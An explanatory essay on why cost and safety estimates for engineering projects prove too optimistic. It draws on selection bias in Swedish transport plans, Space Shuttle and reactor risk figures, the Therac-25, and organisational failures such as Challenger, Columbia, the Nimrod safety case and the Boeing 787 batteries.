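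Eliasson and Fosgerau estimated how large the effect could be using 461 road and rail investments shortlisted for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the highest predicted ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30 per cent led to average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15 per cent, rising to around 30 per cent when the standard deviation was 50 per cent. They also simulated tougher competition by copying the list until it held 4,610 projects and choosing a tenth of them. With a standard deviation of 40 per cent, the chosen projects' predicted costs were almost 40 per cent too low and their predicted benefits almost 30 per cent too high.

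Average overruns in a review of 21 empirical studies ranged from zero to 50 per cent, so selection could in principle account for all of a typical overrun. For that to happen, estimates would have to be as noisy as the simulation assumed, which Eliasson and Fosgerau could not measure, and they would have to influence which projects are chosen. Some studies have found that benefit–cost ratios barely affect which projects governments pick, but money is scarce enough that predicted cost nearly always has some influence.

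Selection also weakens two other arguments that forecasters lie. Overruns will stay the same for seventy years, without anyone failing to learn, if estimates remain equally noisy and competition equally fierce. Selection also implies that railways should do worse than roads, because they compete harder for funds. But it cannot explain why planners told Wachs that they had manipulated the figures. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deliberate deception occurs, and claim to have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

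### The design that looks safest

The same thing happens when an organisation chooses by estimated risk. Suppose the chemical company from the earlier example asks for ten shutdown system designs, all of which would fail once in 1,000 demands. Honest engineers estimate each failure rate separately. Their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, so about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 3.2 of the true rate, and estimates are too high as often as too low.

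The company picks the design with the lowest estimate. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the centre. The standard deviation here is 0.5 orders of magnitude, so that is 0.77 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 5.9. The company will therefore typically choose a design that seems to fail once in 5,900 demands, and believe that it is about six times safer than it is. The factor would be about 1.9 with two designs and about 18 with a hundred.

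Choosing the design that looks safest does some good if the designs really differ. Suppose their true failure rates also have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. The chosen design will then typically look about twelve times safer than the average design, but really be about 3.5 times safer. The company would be right to build it, but shouldn't put the original estimate in its safety case, because that estimate overstates how safe the design is.

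A single design can have the same problem. An engineer who tries several reasonable sets of assumptions and reports the one that meets the safety target has also chosen the most optimistic of several noisy estimates. She may see nothing wrong, because she can defend each assumption. The mistake would probably stay hidden through years without a failure.

### When the costs rise

The Swedish Transport Administration plans and builds the country's national roads and railways. Eliasson, who works there and at Linköping University, followed 292 of its investments through the national plans of 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022. Estimated costs rose by an average of 28 per cent as projects moved from early to late planning, but by only 7 per cent between the go-ahead for construction and completion. In an overlapping set of 276 finished projects, the final cost averaged 4 per cent above the estimate at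 the go-ahead, and the median difference was 1 per cent.

The size of an overrun depends heavily on which estimate is treated as the basis for the decision. Sweden formally makes its final decision late, when the estimates are good. Eliasson argues that in practice it decides when a project first enters the national plan, because the government rarely drops one after that, a pattern he calls lock-in. Each revision of the plan usually removes fewer than a handful of projects, and often none. If he is right, overruns should be measured against the early estimate, even though it is legally provisional.

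Lock-in can also raise costs by itself. Once cancellation is unlikely, project managers care more about finishing than about finding a cheaper design, and they find it hard to refuse additions. A municipality whose consent is needed can demand extras in return. Outside promoters also have more reason to give a low estimate at the start, since a project that gets into the plan is almost certain to stay there.

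Eliasson doubts that the Administration itself understates costs on purpose, because its budget depends on total national funding rather than on the estimates for individual projects. The argument is reasonable, though it comes from someone inside the organisation. He adds that the government sometimes orders the Administration to include a project before anyone has assessed the costs in detail.

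Between entering the plan and being ready to start, projects became almost 60 per cent more expensive on average, but a minority with enormous increases pulled up that average. Costs rose by 20 per cent or less for half of the projects, and the most common change was close to zero. If all promoters routinely cut a quarter from their estimates, the most common change should be well above zero. The pattern seems more consistent with planners estimating the most likely cost and leaving out unlikely but expensive problems, as people who take the inside view tend to do. A few badly misrepresented projects among many honestly estimated ones could also produce it.

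### Telling the causes apart

All four explanations predict overruns, so more data on final costs will not distinguish between them. To establish deception, an investigator needs to know what forecasters believed when they made the estimate. Early drafts, internal emails, testimony and the figures a company gave its bank can show this. A board could also ask engineers for private estimates that will not affect approval, and compare them with the official ones.

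To test for selection, the board could have a second team estimate the cost of each winning project without seeing the first estimate. If selection was the only cause, the second estimates should be right on average, because they played no part in choosing the projects. If they are also too low, and the second team has nothing to gain, optimism is the more likely explanation. Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest another test, which needs only data on completed projects. In their model, the better a chosen project really is, the less its forecast exaggerates its payoff. With a threshold of 100 in the table, accepted projects worth 80 fall short of their forecasts by 20, and those worth 100 by an average of 10. But the promoter of a poor project also has more reason to exaggerate, so lying could produce the same pattern.

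Comparing different kinds of forecaster also helps distinguish deception from self-deception. Computer game companies release many titles and so get plenty of practice, yet they keep missing the dates they announce. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute this to bluffing, since an early date may discourage customers from buying a rival's game. Small business owners, by contrast, risk their own money and gain nothing by fooling themselves. A third of entrepreneurs consider their success certain, although more than 80 per cent of such ventures fail. For changes of scope, basic records are missing. Eliasson found that Swedish planning documents at best record what planners added or removed, and rarely what it cost.

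The cause matters because a remedy for one cause can be useless or harmful for another. Consulting the record of similar projects may help sincere optimists. To deter lying, Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend making the bodies that propose and approve a project share the cost of overruns, and having private lenders risk at least a third of the capital without a state guarantee. If selection caused the overrun, penalizing the forecasters would punish honest people whose estimate happened to win, and would teach the next team to pad its figures. It is better to make the winning estimate less optimistic, with a larger correction if it had many rivals or was very uncertain. Adding the same percentage to every candidate's cost makes the total budget more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged, and demanding a higher predicted payoff usually widens the gap between forecast and result. When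 the design is still changing, it is sensible to postpone the commitment and put a price on each change.

Eliasson thinks the cause of rosy forecasts matters less than it might seem, because the main remedy is always to investigate more projects than the budget can pay for and cancel those that become too expensive. This makes sense for costs, which become much clearer before construction starts. But an organisation that waits for the true failure rate to become clear before deciding whether to cancel a project may learn it from an accident. It has to correct the estimate beforehand, and the right correction depends on why the estimate was too low.

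## How far off have engineers' estimates of failure been?

An organisation needs some idea of how wrong estimates of failure usually are before it can correct its own. There is much less evidence on this than there is for railways and roads, because few safety-critical systems have both a numerical estimate of failure and enough use to test it. The Space Shuttle, NASA's reusable crewed spacecraft, had both. It flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two vehicles with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

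### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

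Two Shuttles were lost in 135 flights, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million at management's figure of 1 in 100,000, and 39 per cent at the engineers' figure. The record therefore rules out management's figure, but it doesn't show that the engineers were exactly right, since a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average risk runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

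IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) explains that NASA had to estimate the Shuttle's risk of failure because it planned to use one to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered Jupiter probe. The first contractor, J. H. Wiggins Co., noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically once in every 34 to 59 launches. The committee overseeing the contract decided that this record was out of date. It assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each of the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters, then added a second figure of 1 in 10,000. In 1983 a team at Teledyne Energy Systems reviewed this work for the Air Force and complained that Wiggins had set the risk levels "apparently per sponsor direction". Using the same kind of data, the team concluded that a booster would fail about once in 100 launches.

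The table adds later estimates, most of which Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett collected in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

| Year | Who made the estimate | Basis | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co. | Committee's judgment in place of rocket records | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Robert Weatherwax, co-author of the Teledyne study | Rocket records | About 1 in 35 |
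| 1985 | NASA's Johnson Space Center | Engineering judgment | 1 in 100,000, for a fractured booster case or joint |
| 1988 | Planning Research Corp., for NASA | New study for the Galileo launch | 1 in 78, from launch to release of the payload |
| 1995 | NASA | Risk model of some systems | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Unpublished analysis | Similar model, with its parts not integrated | 1 in 234 |
| 2009 | NASA | Full risk model | 1 in 85 |
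| 2011 | NASA, in retrospect | Full risk model, applied to the first flight | 1 in 12 |

The Johnson Space Center figure covered only one way of losing a Shuttle. Yet five weeks after the Challenger accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a congressional committee that 1 in 1,000 was probably "a little pessimistic". He put the actual risk at 1 in 100,000, which he said was also the design objective. It is hard to tell whether NASA's managers believed this figure. They had a reason to understate the risk, because the Shuttle had been short of political support since the early 1970s. But a retired NASA director told IEEE Spectrum that some people at the agency had begun to confuse desire with reality.

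The last row comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which took the model NASA had built after both accidents and applied it to earlier versions of the vehicle. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a newspaper account with slightly higher figures, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. Those figures imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, but only one happened. At those risks, there would be one loss or none about a quarter of the time, so a risk of around 1 in 10 is plausible, though the flights alone could not establish it.

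John Shannon, the Shuttle programme's manager, was only partly right when he said in 2011 that there had been "no way to know at the time". Weatherwax's estimate, made three years before the first loss, was within a factor of three of the retrospective one. Feynman describes a similar calculation by the range safety officer, who counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable failure rate for mature rockets and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so even a rate of 1 in 100 would mean a booster failure about once in 50 flights. NASA could have used these records to anticipate a booster failure like the one that destroyed Challenger, but not the damage that insulating foam did to Columbia's wing.

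### How much would a better analysis have helped?

A probabilistic risk assessment lists the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimates the probability of each and adds them up. Benjamin and colleagues estimated what such an assessment would have predicted just before Challenger's last flight. They took a retrospective model of the shuttle's risk and replaced its early figures for booster failure, which destroyed Challenger, and debris strikes, which doomed Columbia, with much lower present-day ones. They found that the actual risk was about five times what the assessment would have predicted.

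The factor of five is rough, because the lower figures describe a vehicle NASA had already repaired, and an analyst in 1986 might have guessed higher or lower. But it is far smaller than the factor of more than 8,000 between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 12, so most of management's error didn't come from unforeseeable dangers. Engineers knew before each accident that the seals in the booster joints could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the vehicle, but they underestimated how likely either problem was to destroy it.

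Later estimates did not steadily improve. The 1998 figure was more optimistic than the 1995 one. In the late 1990s, a change in how NASA applied the foam increased debris strikes and raised the total risk by about 80 per cent. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, put the risk at 1 in 85 (range 1 in 59 to 1 in 123). They noted that this agreed well with the record of two losses in 129 flights. But they knew about both accidents when they built the model, and the estimate was for an improved vehicle, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the model was accurate.

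Feynman found four estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail. NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The main engines never destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. If each estimate is read as the chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight, the probability of that record was almost 100 per cent at 1 in 100,000 and 64 per cent at 1 in 300, so even 135 flights are too few to show which of those estimates was closer. At 2 in 100 the probability was only 7 per cent, so the consultant's higher figure may have been too pessimistic, unless later changes made the engines safer.

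### New rockets

Like the Shuttle, other launch systems have tended to be most dangerous at the start. Benjamin and colleagues examined nineteen systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999. About 28 per cent of these systems' first few launches failed to reach orbit, compared with 7 per cent of all their launches. A forecast for a new rocket's first launches based on the long-run rate would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about four.

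The gap varied between rockets. In the 2014 conference version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues estimated the ratio of a rocket's initial risk to the part of that risk due to known causes. It was about ten for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, three for the American Atlas and one for Delta. Delta's designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced its unreliable parts. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the Soviet figure to extreme time pressure. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of haste from that of new technology, and the ratios come from failure records rather than forecasts. But they suggest that one correction factor will not fit every design.

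Risk also doesn't always fall as experience accumulates. Benjamin and colleagues fitted curves in which the chance of losing a vehicle halves about every 40 flights, but Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps. It barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and it fell substantially only after accidents exposed them.

### Nuclear reactors

The Reactor Safety Study, published in the United States in 1975, was the first modern, full-scale probabilistic risk assessment. It estimated that a US commercial reactor would suffer a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, about once in 20,000 years of operation. Benjamin and colleagues compared this with three accidents worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Three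 reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives one per 3,000 reactor-years, almost seven times the predicted rate.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the prediction than it looks. If the prediction was right, the expected number of accidents was 0.75, and the chance of three or more was about 4 per cent. The worldwide record also pools very different designs, and the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet type that the American analysts had not set out to assess. Excluding Chernobyl but keeping all 15,000 reactor-years, which favours the study, still gives 2.7 times the predicted rate. But even if the prediction was right, there would be about a 17 per cent chance of two or more accidents.

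Benjamin and colleagues also point out that the first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the prediction. They conclude that the true risk when the study appeared was four to ten times its estimate. The upper figure is doubtful because a period that ends soon after an accident exaggerates the accident rate. But if later reactors are safer, the average rate over fifty years understates the danger of the early ones and overstates the danger of a new one.

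The causes of the accidents are more informative than their rate. At Three Mile Island, poor diagnostic equipment in the control room helped turn a fault into a core melt, and the study's analysts had not included this factor. The Chernobyl accident began when operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk, and note that one such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction. However, one event is very weak confirmation, and a regulator must consider the total risk, including risks the model omits. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, noted that analysts still disagreed about how far Three Mile Island had refuted the study.

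### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) counted six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent overdoses. According to the Online Ethics Center, the Therac-25 relied more on software, and software errors were a main cause of the overdoses.

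AECL's engineers had analysed what would happen if each component failed. But according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, they treated any combination of software faults as a single event, and did not assess how or why such faults might occur. AECL could not reproduce the accidents that were later reported. It assumed that the hardware was at fault, made a fix involving a microswitch, and claimed the machine was now 100,000 times safer. It later used this figure as evidence that the machine could not have caused a patient's radiation burn.

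*The Therac-25 Incidents* offers a possible explanation for the number. A microswitch typically fails about once in 100,000 uses, and AECL may have multiplied that probability by the failure probabilities of the other interlocks. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and it applies only to overdoses that the switch can prevent. If hardware had accounted for 90 per cent of the risk and software for 10 per cent, even a perfect switch would have made the machine only ten times safer, because the software risk would have remained.

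Six accidents alone are not enough to calculate how many times too low AECL's estimate was, because a failure rate also depends on the number of treatments. The claimed improvement was still unfounded, because the calculation left out the part of the machine that was causing the injuries.

### Cases that became famous because they failed

Accident investigations provide a biased sample of engineers' estimates. Suppose engineers correctly estimate that each of 1,000 plants has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident during its lifetime. About ten plants will have one. If a study covers only those ten, the engineers will look overconfident even though every estimate was right.

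The Shuttle and the Therac-25 are well known because of their accidents, so they can't show how often engineers are too optimistic. But this selection bias can't explain the Shuttle estimate of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, only roughly one in a million Shuttle programmes would lose two vehicles in 135 flights. Counts of rocket launches and reactor-years are less biased because they include successes. There is also a bias in the other direction, because nobody investigates a risk estimate that is too low but has not yet led to an accident.

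Some estimates have been far too pessimistic. During the Apollo programme, NASA hired General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely, and the company put it at less than 5 per cent. Apollo crews landed and returned safely on six of seven attempts, which would be almost impossible if the chance on each had been that low. This account relies on the memory of Haggai Cohen, NASA's former deputy chief engineer. The design may also have improved after the study.

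The pessimistic figure also did harm by making it easier to dismiss better evidence of risk later. Cohen told IEEE Spectrum that NASA's administrator disbanded the effort, fearing the figure would damage the agency if it became public, and that NASA then deliberately avoided numerical risk assessment. When engineers later assessed the Shuttle, they lacked much of the data they needed because NASA had chosen not to collect it. By 1985 the Johnson Space Center was arguing that standard failure rates were too pessimistic for crewed spacecraft.

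### Testing engineers before the outcome is known

Experiments avoid the problem of choosing cases after an accident, because engineers make their predictions before the outcome is known. In 1976 Hynes and Vanmarcke reported asking expert engineers how high an embankment could be built before it collapsed. According to Strigini, the engineers' predictions fell into two clusters, and the embankment collapsed at a height between them, outside both groups' 95 per cent confidence limits.

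One group was therefore too optimistic about the embankment's strength, the other was too pessimistic, and both were overconfident. A company that consulted only one group would have received a precise answer with no hint that other experts disagreed. Because all the engineers were predicting the same collapse, an unusual patch of soil could have made them all wrong together, so the test counts as one trial rather than many.

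Strigini gives other examples of overconfident experts. Physicists have repeatedly corrected the accepted values of physical constants by more than the stated uncertainty. In one experiment, software engineers consistently believed that they found more bugs by testing programs than by inspecting them, but records showed that they found more by inspection. Strigini also cites work that found overconfidence in predictions of failure rates. He warns that his sources lean towards a pessimistic view of human judgment and that researchers have studied few practising engineers directly, so these examples don't show how large engineers' errors typically are.

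His explanation is that people become expert by seeing many similar problems and learning the right answers. Engineers can learn to spot design flaws this way because someone can check whether the flaw is there. They cannot learn to judge the probability of rare failures this way because years without an accident are weak evidence that an estimate was right, as with the reactor shutdown system.

An engineer who claims from experience that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours would need to have seen similar systems achieve that rate, which is rarely possible. Strigini argues that it is more reasonable to trust an expert who doubts that a system will be reliable enough, because that expert may well have seen similar systems fail.

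## How does an organisation come to trust a safety process that does not work?

Wrong estimates of the risk of failure do more harm because reviews, tests and safety cases do not reliably expose them. NASA's engineers knew for years about the faults that destroyed Challenger and Columbia. They reviewed both faults repeatedly, and after each review NASA cleared the Shuttle to fly.

### A known fault becomes normal

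Each Shuttle booster was built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. The gas sometimes eroded the rings, so engineers looked for the cause and added a heat-resistant putty. When erosion recurred, a second ring in the joint still held the gas back. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the Shuttle kept returning safely. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its O-ring requirements rather than stop flying to redesign the joint.

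The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People come to accept a departure from the design because they have lived with it and nothing has gone wrong. Her *System Effects* compares the two accidents and finds no cover-up, since everyone at NASA knew about the erosion and the foam. The evidence was hard to interpret at the time. A flight with little or no damage often followed a bad one, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some of the worst damage occurred in such unusual circumstances that nobody expected it to happen again. Engineers came to see recurring damage as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

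The foam on the Shuttle's external fuel tank had an even longer history. The original design requirement was that the tank shed no debris, but it shed a lot on the first flight. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) trace how NASA dealt with one large piece, the left bipod ramp.

| Flight | What the ramp did | How NASA dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | Came off and struck the heat-resistant tiles | The review before the next flight discussed repairs but not future risk |
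| STS-50 | Came off and caused the largest area of tile damage up to then | Closed the report as an "accepted risk" |
| STS-112 | Came off again | Slides for the next flight called the tank safe to fly, with "no added risk" |
| STS-107 | Struck Columbia's left wing | Judged it safe to land, and Columbia broke up on re-entry |

A report that accompanied the slides after STS-112 gave a 99 per cent chance that the area would shed no foam. The calculation left out several known losses, averaged the left ramp with the right one, and counted the ramp as having stayed in place on flights with no record of its condition. Accident investigators later put the chance of losing the left ramp at about 10 per cent, compared with the 1 per cent implied by the report.

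The safe landings were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Rae and Alexander list four flights before Columbia's last on which the left ramp came off, and all four returned. If each such loss had a one-in-five chance of destroying the vehicle, the chance of four safe returns would still be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. With a one-in-two risk it would be about 6 per cent, so the four returns were evidence against a risk that high but could not rule out one in five.

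By Columbia's last flight, the burden of proof had shifted to the people who were worried. Before anyone had started to analyse the foam strike, managers said it posed no safety issue. Engineers then had to "produce evidence that the system was unsafe", in the words of the accident report that Rae and Alexander quote. When the evidence is too thin to prove either safety or danger, the side with the burden of proof loses. The team assessing the strike used a computer model called Crater, which predicted dangerous damage, but the team believed that the model overestimated the damage and relied on its own judgment instead. It also asked for images of the wing, but nobody passed the request on, so the engineers had to prove the danger without the pictures that might have shown it.

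The engineers who warned about the cold before Challenger's launch also lacked enough data to persuade managers that it was unsafe to fly. Allan McDonald, a senior engineer at the company that made the boosters, refused to sign the launch document. His boss signed it instead, as Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made* recounts.

Vaughan attributes much of this to schedule pressure. Keeping to the schedule helped NASA secure its annual funding from Congress. The agency stopped flying to fix clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it did not make time to thoroughly analyse ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers could not easily correct this, because they depended on the project's own engineers for information. Each time a project team accepted the fault, its conclusion became part of the evidence for the next review.

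### Near misses that count as successes

Vaughan's account is an interpretation of two accidents, but experiments can test whether people treat a lucky escape as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's decisions led to a successful mission in one version, a near miss in another and a failure in a third. Participants rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and both differently from the one whose mission failed.

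In later experiments, people who learned about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option than people who did not. In one of these experiments, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone failure data but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information felt safer, though they did not necessarily think that failure had become less probable. These results are evidence that near misses lead people to take more risk, but a simulated mission cannot show how much more risk a manager would take at work.

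Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose an engineer finds a new fault and thinks it equally likely that the fault causes an accident one time in two or one time in twenty. She then puts the chance of an accident at 27.5 per cent each time the fault occurs. If it occurs once without causing an accident, the lower figure becomes more plausible, and her estimate should fall to 20.5 per cent. But if she had expected the fault once in 1,000 operations and it appeared within the first ten, she should also expect it more often, and her estimate of the overall risk may rise. The Synergist's *Warning, or False Alarm* (2015) suggests that people see a near miss as a warning if they already know that the behaviour often causes accidents, and as reassurance if they don't know how dangerous it is. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether rational updating could explain their results, but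 concluded that people's sense of danger fell even when their estimate of the probability did not.

A near miss can make people complacent or prompt them to act, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes research on two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina instead, but the researchers found no evidence that this false alarm discouraged people from evacuating when Fran approached.

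BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports a study of anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. It found that NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the significance of the project. This is a correlation within one agency, and it may arise because leaders talk more about safety after an event that has already made everyone more alert.

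People working to a deadline are tempted to count a near miss as a success, because investigating a warning takes time. After STS-112 lost its foam ramp and landed safely, NASA cleared the next flight without resolving the problem. When foam struck Columbia on the mission after that, managers and engineers had a recent official reason to call it harmless. Many of them would have had to contradict a review they had taken part in to say otherwise.

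An organisation can also misjudge its own reliability when its statistics leave out near misses. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* points out that if analysts count only successes and failures, a programme with several near misses can look more reliable than a consistently healthy one that had a single unusual failure.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) records that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

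Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, found that the safety case had taken nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers. In a passage quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*, he blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but the aircraft was ageing and engineers had extensively modified it, so the people preparing the safety case should have checked whether the record still applied. Instead, as Rae and Alexander note, the people who commissioned the safety case saw it as a way to document the existing "high level of corporate confidence".

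Schedule pressure is harder to trace in the Nimrod case than at NASA. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said the ministry was going through funding cuts and a major reorganisation while the safety case was being prepared. It probably also mattered that the Nimrod was already in service. Rae and Alexander argue that when people have little time or money to fix a new problem, they can still work diligently, but they put their effort into supporting existing beliefs.

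Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the investigation of the Therac-25, thinks safety cases encourage this kind of failure. One of her objections, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases (2025)*, is confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence to support a conclusion they have already reached. In *The Next Accident Awaits (2014)*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Rae relays her concern that regulators may adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging them. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without confirmation bias.

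Defenders of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins regard confirmation bias as a credible risk, but argue that some other objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write a safety case at the end of development. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, asked on the mailing list why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a related discussion, notes that some companies present the same case for the same equipment in civil aerospace and under safety-case rules.

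The best answer to Ladkin is that civil aviation has had similar failures, including the Boeing 787 batteries described below. But these failures also weaken Leveson's argument that safety cases are especially prone to bias, because the same bias can arise wherever people have to demonstrate that a system is safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the safety case but rename it a "risk case". To show that another approach is better, researchers would have to compare how many serious faults each finds in similar systems.

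### Tests with little power to find a fault

Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people more confidence than is justified by its ability to reveal real problems. Even a thorough, expensive activity carried out in good faith can have this defect.

A passed test is strong evidence of safety only if safe systems pass it much more often than unsafe ones do. Suppose the chemical company's board is 90 per cent sure that its shutdown system is sound, and orders a test that 99 per cent of sound systems pass. If only 10 per cent of unsound systems pass, a pass should raise the board's confidence to about 99 per cent. If 95 per cent of unsound systems pass, a pass should raise that confidence only to 90.4 per cent. Ten passes in this weaker test should raise it only to about 93 per cent, even if the results were independent.

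The Boeing 787 shows how several weak checks can produce great confidence. In January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a parked 787, and nine days later another battery failed in flight and forced an emergency landing. In both incidents, a short circuit in one cell caused overheating that spread to other cells. Boeing's safety assessment had put the chance of a battery cell venting with smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. The two incidents happened within the first 52,000 flight hours, a rate nearly 400,000 times that estimate.

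The estimate relied on the assumption that a short circuit would not spread beyond one cell. The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had tested this by driving a steel nail through a cell. It properly documented only one such test, which used a development unit instead of the final design and did not reach the battery's maximum operating temperature. The company also scanned every finished battery for defects, but at settings that could not show the debris and wrinkles it was looking for.

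GS Yuasa had more than 14,000 similar cells in service, and none had overheated uncontrollably. That record is still statistically consistent with a failure in about one cell in 4,700 over the same period of use. Thales, which designed the subsystem, relied on GS Yuasa's figures, and Boeing relied on Thales's analysis. The Federal Aviation Administration therefore reviewed findings of safety from three companies that all depended on the same few tests.

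A test that detects a problem doesn't help if people blame the result on the test. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010, the crew lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to check whether a cement barrier was sealing the well. The pressure rose again in three tests, which indicated a leak. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which pressure from outside squeezed the pipe, and repeated the test on a different pipe. The pressure there stayed low, so they accepted the test as a pass, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out, and 11 people died.

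Australia's Home Insulation Program, an economic stimulus scheme that paid for insulation in private homes, is the clearest example of a deadline's effect. Officials treated its start date of 1 July 2009 as non-negotiable. In February 2009, industry representatives told them about deaths in New Zealand involving reflective foil insulation. The officials and their consultants held risk workshops, but the resulting risk register left out training and workplace safety. Four installers later died, two of them electrocuted while fixing foil with metal staples. Earlier drafts of the project plan had shown more concern about these dangers, so the risk assessment left the officials less aware of them than before.

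Plans for rare disasters can be even harder to check, because an organisation may never have to use them. In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for nuclear meltdowns, nuclear war and huge oil spills, including oil companies' plans for cleaning up spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska. He called these plans fantasy documents and argued that they had no chance of working but served as symbols of control. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) describes such planning as a way to reassure the people whose lives might be in danger.

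A fantasy document can reassure people even if its writers privately doubt it, whereas probative blindness misleads decision-makers. The two can occur together if managers start to believe a plan that their organisation wrote for the public. Deadlines probably encourage such plans, since a company that needs permission to operate can finish a document on time even if nobody knows how to clean up a spill.

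### Would these habits look so bad without the accidents?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. Investigators know which of many anomalies caused an accident, which the engineers did not know beforehand. Vaughan notes that the Shuttle had anomalies on every mission, so NASA could not have grounded it for each one. She also warns that investigators looking back after the Columbia accident tend to miss any accidents that the reforms after Challenger prevented.

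The choice of cases also limits what this evidence can show. *Avoision's How to Avoid Catastrophe (2019)* quotes near-miss researchers who found that "multiple near misses preceded (and foreshadowed) every disaster and business crisis we studied", but near misses may also be common in organisations that never have a disaster. Rae and Alexander chose four accidents whose existing accounts emphasised beliefs about safety, so finding false confidence in all four does not show that it is usual before accidents. They say that conditions such as a strong prior belief in safety, or no time to fix new problems, exist in many and perhaps most organisations that work with safety-critical systems.

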